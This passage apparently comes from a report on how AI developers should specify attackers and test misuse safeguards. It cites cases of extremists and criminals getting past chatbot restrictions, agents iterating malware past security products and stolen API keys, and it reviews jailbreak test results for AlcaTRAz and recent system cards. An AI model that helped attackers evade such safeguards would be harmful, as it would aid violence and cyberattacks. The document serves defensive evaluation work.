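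Most of the accounts were less ambitious. About 69% used the model to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The scores also measure how worrying an account was, and give little information about how its owner dealt with refusals. These figures are therefore not enough to sort the 832 accounts into opportunistic, determined and adaptive attackers.

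Anthropic reported in September that the espionage group's methods had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software now reproduces much of what the group had to build. Building such tools takes level 3 on Zhang's scale of technical sophistication, but a person at a lower level can download them. A specification should therefore record which tools the attacker can get as well as which he can build.

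Two of the cases in the report also bear on how to specify an attacker:

- Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tried again until none did. This is how a determined attacker treats a safety filter, except that the software does the work.
- Criminals who had broken into a company's systems took a key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on new customers would not have stopped them, because the key belonged to a real one.

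Individual cases suggest that some attackers need little skill of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. A CyberScoop article on the September 2026 report mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing software exploits, and says that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The cases are weak evidence for that broad claim, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and calls them untypical. They show that an unskilled person can now run a serious operation, but they don't show how many unskilled people do.

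### What former fighters reported

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge took a different approach and held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said that both of the group's main factions used AI to plan attacks, work on weapons and review operations afterwards.

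The group seems to have been taught how to get past safeguards. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that former members said foreign operatives trained them and supplied laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. According to Prothom Alo's *এআই দিয়ে কীভাবে বোমা তৈরি, হামলার পরিকল্পনা ও যুদ্ধকৌশল ঠিক করছে আইএস*, the trainers gathered senior members in a room and used a projector to show them how to question a chatbot and avoid its restrictions. The group also had accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and reports that both factions set up special AI units.

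These fighters don't fit neatly into one tier. Each of them copied methods that somebody else had worked out, as an opportunistic attacker does, but the group had the money, accounts and patience of a determined attacker. A specification that covers copied jailbreaks only from people who give up after ten attempts would leave out such a group.

The study's interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but Prothom Alo says they cover AI use only in 2023 and 2024. Current models have different safeguards and can give better help. The accounts rest on memory, and some may be exaggerated. One former commander claimed that the chatbots had answered every question, whereas Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, says only that users got past "some safeguards".

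Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which AI models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

### Attackers whom nobody caught

A provider's records contain only the attackers it detected, and careless attackers are easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 opportunistic, 100 determined and 10 adaptive attackers use a service each year, and the provider catches 50%, 10% and 1% of them respectively. It will catch about 500 opportunistic and 10 determined attackers a year, but only one adaptive attacker every ten years on average. A provider that relied on these records would estimate that 98% of attackers are opportunistic, when the true share is 90%, and might conclude that there are no adaptive attackers.

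Better detection can also look like a change in the attackers. If the provider in the example starts catching 30% of determined attackers, it will record three times as many, even though their real number is the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. Selection could also partly explain the weak link between skill and risk. If the most skilled and dangerous users are also the best at avoiding bans, they are missing from the 832 accounts, which would make skill look less important than it is. OpenAI's and Google's reports on misuse of their models have the same bias.

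Other sources have different gaps. Juelich's interviews don't depend on any provider's detection, but they include only people who left the group and agreed to talk. The EvoHarmBench texts all got past moderation, but they include only those that a reader noticed and reported. Chatbot providers are less likely to get such reports, because the only person who reads a harmful answer is usually the one who wanted it.

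A provider can roughly estimate how many attackers it misses by comparing its own detections with a second source. Suppose its systems identify 200 attackers, while police, journalists and other companies name 50, of whom 20 were already among the 200. The provider caught 40% of the attackers named by outsiders, so its 200 may be about 40% of a true total of around 500. This estimate holds only if outsiders are as likely to notice the attackers the provider missed as the ones it caught. If both sources mostly find careless attackers, the true total is higher.

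### A routine for updating the specification

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. A developer can also compare each case with the attacker specification. There seems to be no standard list of what to log, but these signals correspond to entries already in a specification.

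| What to log | What a change may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar unusual prompts from unrelated accounts | A jailbreak is spreading | Repair it, then add it and its variants to the copied attacks |
| Attempts at each request, and the time between them | Attackers are using software to probe | Raise the number of attempts in the specification |
| Accounts that share payment details, devices or wording | One attacker has more accounts than the developer assumed | Raise the number of accounts |
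| A sudden change in what an established customer asks for | A thief has the customer's key | Suspend the key and add stolen accounts to the specification |
| Long series of actions with little human input | The model is running an operation | Test whole operations as well as single requests |
| Dates of first use, detection and repair | Repairs are getting faster or slower | Revise the estimate of how many people will use a jailbreak |

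Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is working on signals of the fifth kind because standard lists of hacking techniques don't include them. To find out when a jailbreak was first used, a developer has to run the repaired filter on stored conversations, since a successful jailbreak may have looked like an ordinary exchange at the time. The developer has to weigh this against users' privacy. More than one person may also use an account. DW, for example, mentions extremists who share the cost of a ChatGPT subscription.

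A developer should write a new specification when something happens that the old one ruled out. If the specification limits the attacker to 30 accounts and investigators find someone with 100, the limit is wrong. The developer should also revise it if the filter's design leaks, since some determined attackers would then become adaptive ones, or if someone releases a free tool that automates jailbreaking. Another reason is the release of an open-weight model that can do what only the developer's own model could do before. In that case, the revision may show that a safeguard now protects less than it used to. The specification also needs revision when the developer's own model becomes capable of something more dangerous, even if the attackers have not changed.

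Developers should retest after every change to the model or its safeguards, because an improvement in one area doesn't guarantee one in another. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok, the ten universal biological jailbreaks that an expert's combinations had achieved on the older version no longer worked on the newer one. But the newer version had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one in the other four domains, which a test limited to biology would have missed.

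After fixing a jailbreak, the developer should test the original attack, then variants that were not in the filter's training data, and finally ask the person who found it to try again. The last test matters most when the jailbreak exposes a dangerous capability, because it shows whether that person has to start over or can get around the fix in a few hours.

Developers should also run some tests on a regular schedule, even when nothing at the company has changed, because attackers' tools and public jailbreaks keep changing. How often depends on how much work the test takes and how quickly attacks change. A developer might test newly published jailbreaks every week, since this can be mostly automated, and repeat the determined-tier test every three months. An adaptive-tier test takes skilled people much longer, so the developer might run it once a year and before each major release. If a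 new public jailbreak works in the weekly test, the developer should fix the problem immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

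## Stating and checking a claim of robustness

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to turn test results into a claim about particular attackers, then argue that the remaining risk from those attackers is low enough. Test results alone can't justify the decision, because the same results may be good enough for one model and far too weak for another.

### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

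The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for stating and checking a claim of robustness. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template that lists questions a developer can answer while working through the steps.

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve. A developer can start from its own rules, so that "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". The Institute also recommends naming the attackers and any assumptions. An attacker specification belongs here.
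2. List the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as a programme for repairing jailbreaks, keep the others working. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from human testers, fixed sets of attacks and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check the developer's own.
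4. Plan to repeat the assessment, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The Institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The steps don't set a minimum standard of robustness. A developer could complete all five and still release a model whose safeguards an attacker could break in a weekend, as long as the developer had decided that this was acceptable. This makes the first step the most important, because a requirement can't be tested unless it specifies an attacker.

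The American counterpart is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline on misuse risk, numbered AI 800-1 by the standards agency NIST. The last of its seven voluntary objectives is for developers to disclose how they manage misuse risk. The guideline also warns that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. The January 2025 version is a second draft, and it draws on an executive order that President Trump revoked that month. Citations should call it a draft unless NIST has since issued a final version.

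### An example safety case

The justification in the fifth step can be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition from a British defence standard, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is unable to give dangerous help, or that safeguards stop people from getting it.

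*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK Institute, is an example of the second kind. In it, an imaginary developer has a model that could give dangerous help, and claims that the safeguarded version adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The case covers only novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt to cause harm counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

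Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.

When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells them so and adds time to their record, but lets them continue. If it enforced the bans, testers would spend much of their time locked out and the results would vary more. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't try.

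The developer combines these times with six other quantities, which experts estimate, partly from tests of the unprotected model:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that novices spend on an attempt
- *p*_none(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* without the assistant
- *p*_pre(*t*), the same chance with an unprotected assistant
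- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that a novice makes to an unprotected assistant

The expected harm per year in any scenario is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* without any assistant. If *E*(*r*) is the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant follows from

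*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant, but takes longer. The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains *p*_pre instead of *p*_none, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copied it would conclude that even an unprotected assistant adds no risk.

As an invented example, suppose novices make 20 attempts per year, each lasting 60 eight-hour days, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Without an assistant, 0.5% of attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $10 million per year. With an unprotected assistant, novices make two requests a day and 5% of attempts succeed, which raises the expected damage to $100 million per year.

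Testers take an average of two hours to get each answer past the safeguards, and the system would have banned them once every ten answers. If replacing an account takes 20 hours, bans add another two hours per answer. A request that takes four hours of the attacker's time without safeguards now takes eight, so 60 days of work achieve as much as 30 days without safeguards. If 1% of attempts succeed after 30 days without safeguards, the expected damage is $20 million and the uplift is $10 million. A developer with an uplift limit of $15 million could release the model.

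### The assumptions that matter most

Testing provides only some of these numbers. If there were 40 attempts per year instead of 20, the uplift would be $20 million and the developer would have to hold the model back. If the chance of success after 30 days were 2% instead of 1%, the uplift would triple. Both numbers are expert estimates, and more testing of the safeguards would not improve either. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say a developer can choose cautious values, but that too much caution leads to false alarms.

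The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. A public jailbreak would undermine both assumptions, because it would help many attackers at once and might encourage others to try. Clymer's team simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, so the developer had enough time to respond within a month, as the case requires. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary. A month would be too long if an attacker could do the damage in days, a problem the team leaves open.

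Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order, however long each one takes. Real attackers would skip a question that the model keeps refusing and look for the answer elsewhere. With very strong safeguards, the formula can give attackers a lower chance of success than they would have without the assistant, so releasing the model appears to reduce risk. A developer can avoid this error by never letting *p*_post fall below *p*_none.

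The restriction to novices is the easiest assumption to overlook. The determined group in the earlier biology example has training in microbiology and $50,000, either of which puts it outside the case. The developer would need a separate argument that the model can't help such a group. But the testers can be more capable than the modelled attacker. Clymer's team wants them to be better than novices on average and to know at least as much about the safeguards, which makes the estimate more cautious.

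### A form of words for the claim

Even a developer who doesn't calculate risk can state exactly what its tests found. This form covers what a reader needs:

> Between *dates*, *testers* attacked *system, version and active safeguards* while acting as *attacker*, who knew *knowledge of the defence* and could use *hours, money, accounts and attempts*. They sought help with *harm domain*. *Number* of *total requests or attempts* succeeded, as judged by *judge* against *criterion*. The same version refused *share* of *kind of harmless requests*. The tests did not cover *excluded attackers*.

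Suppose a company advertises that its filter "blocks 99% of jailbreaks". The full claim might be:

> Between 7 and 11 September 2026, our staff attacked version 3.2 of the assistant, with all filters on, imitating an attacker who copies public jailbreaks. This attacker knows nothing about the filters, has one account, spends no money and gives up on a prompt after ten attempts. They combined each of 100 jailbreaks published before September with each of ten requests about chemical weapons. Of the 1,000 combinations, 10 succeeded. We counted a combination as successful if a chemist found at least half as much detail in the answer as an unprotected model gives. The same version refused 12 of 10,000 harmless chemistry questions. We did not test reworded jailbreaks or attackers who know how the filters work.

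The claim now clearly covers only opportunistic attackers, so it might support releasing a shop's chatbot but not a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The claim leaves open whether the ten successes came from ten jailbreaks that each worked on one request or from a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. In the second case, the filter still blocks 99% of combinations, but anyone who copies that jailbreak gets an answer every time. The company should therefore also report the largest number of requests on which any one jailbreak succeeded. If no attempt succeeded, the company needs to report the number of attempts, because the rule of three depends on it.

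### Judging AlcaTRAz

AlcaTRAz, the September 2026 defence by Reš and colleagues, is a good test of this form because its designers are clear about their attacker. The defence inserts punctuation at certain places in a prompt before the model reads it. This is meant to disrupt jailbreaks, which often depend on exact wording, while keeping ordinary questions understandable. An evolutionary search found the insertion rule by trying many candidates on 230 prompts and keeping and recombining the best.

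Reš's team distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, attackers who know that it exists but don't know its rule, and attackers who know the rule and can design prompts around it. This report calls the last kind adaptive attackers. The team tested only the first kind, using prompts fixed in advance, and states that it makes no claim about adaptive attackers.

The test gave 33 open-weight models 1,120 harmful requests about hacking and other subjects, both unaltered and disguised by 22 known attacks. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). It also rated answers to 1,120 harmless questions, for which 10 is the best score.

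| Defence | Average for harmful requests | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Average for harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM (drops random parts of the prompt) | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization (tells the model to put safety first) | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard (a guard model) | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz nearly halved the share of highly compliant answers, with little loss on harmless questions. In the form above, the claim would be that fixed prompts from attackers unaware of the defence got a highly compliant answer 26.9% of the time, according to an automated judge. This doesn't establish robustness even against opportunistic attackers. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 96% chance of getting at least one such answer. The test doesn't measure how often ten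 real attempts would succeed.

The results for harmless questions don't include a false refusal rate, so a fall of 0.27 points could mean that every answer got slightly worse or that the model stopped answering about 3% of the questions. The questions were also short and mostly factual. Extra punctuation could do more damage to code, which the team did not test.

The same judge model guided the search for the rule and scored the final test. The rule may therefore reflect the judge's quirks, even though the team used different prompts for the two stages. Reš and colleagues acknowledge this and want an independent judge and human reviewers to check the ranking.

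Reš's team also reports that AlcaTRAz had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of pairings of a model with an attack. This result depends partly on Llama Guard's very poor score on harmless questions. In Young's test, a version of Llama Guard let nearly all harmless prompts through, so the poor score may come from how Reš's team set up the filter, as they suggest. A better setup would refuse fewer harmless questions but probably also fewer harmful ones, so it is unclear which defence would then score higher.

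The untested attackers are a realistic threat. The paper illustrates the learned rule and the code is public, so anyone can try prompts against the defence in private. Random search, an automated attack that had not been adapted to the defence, still had a median score of 8 with AlcaTRAz in place. The designers recommend AlcaTRAz only as one layer among several, which is as much as their evidence supports.

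### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model "refuses 91.5% of requests" on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement doesn't specify an attacker, a budget or a false refusal rate for this test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplies some of the missing details. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the product's filters, on a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the improvement because the prompts targeted the older models' weaknesses. OpenAI gives the same explanation for the older models' low scores. With the filters on, Astra would presumably block more than 91.5%.

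The card also describes tests that represent stronger attackers. The tiers in this table are this report's classification, not OpenAI's.

| Test | Closest tier | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks written against earlier models | Opportunistic | Model alone | Refused 91.5–98.3%, depending on the subject |
| Conversations in which the attacker reacts to answers | Determined (OpenAI calls it adaptive) | Model alone | Better than earlier models, plotted against the number of attempts |
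| OpenAI's own search, with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies | Adaptive | Model with safeguards | Found new jailbreaks, for which OpenAI added protections |
| Four outside firms, which could see what stage blocked an attempt | Adaptive, partly informed | Model with safeguards | Found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

OpenAI thus tested against all three tiers and gave its own testers more information than most real attackers would have. But the results for the adaptive tier are the hardest to interpret, because the card doesn't report how many hours the firms spent or how many attempts they made.

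OpenAI estimates that one part of its own search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, that would cost about $300,000, far more than either attacker in the biology example could spend. But this is the total for that part of the search, not the cost of the first success. OpenAI based its release decision on a fuller internal report, which may give that cost.

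The card's threat model also includes attackers who take over a trusted customer's account, but none of the four results in the table measures what these attackers could do.

In one outside test, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried both harmful and harmless requests on the same safeguarded version of Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also did not allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Safeguards can restrict legitimate users much more in cybersecurity. Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks in which defenders build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, compared with 92% for users with vetted access.

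Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. This suggests that a successful attacker would gain little more from Opus 5 than from Fable 5, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is as hard to jailbreak.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic also claims Opus 5's cyber classifiers will trigger 85% less often. This is partly because the rules now let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. The figure describes how often the classifiers intervene and doesn't specify an attacker, so on its own it can't show how many attacks they still catch. Fewer interventions could mean fewer false refusals, more missed attacks or both. The figure also doesn't carry over to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in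 September.
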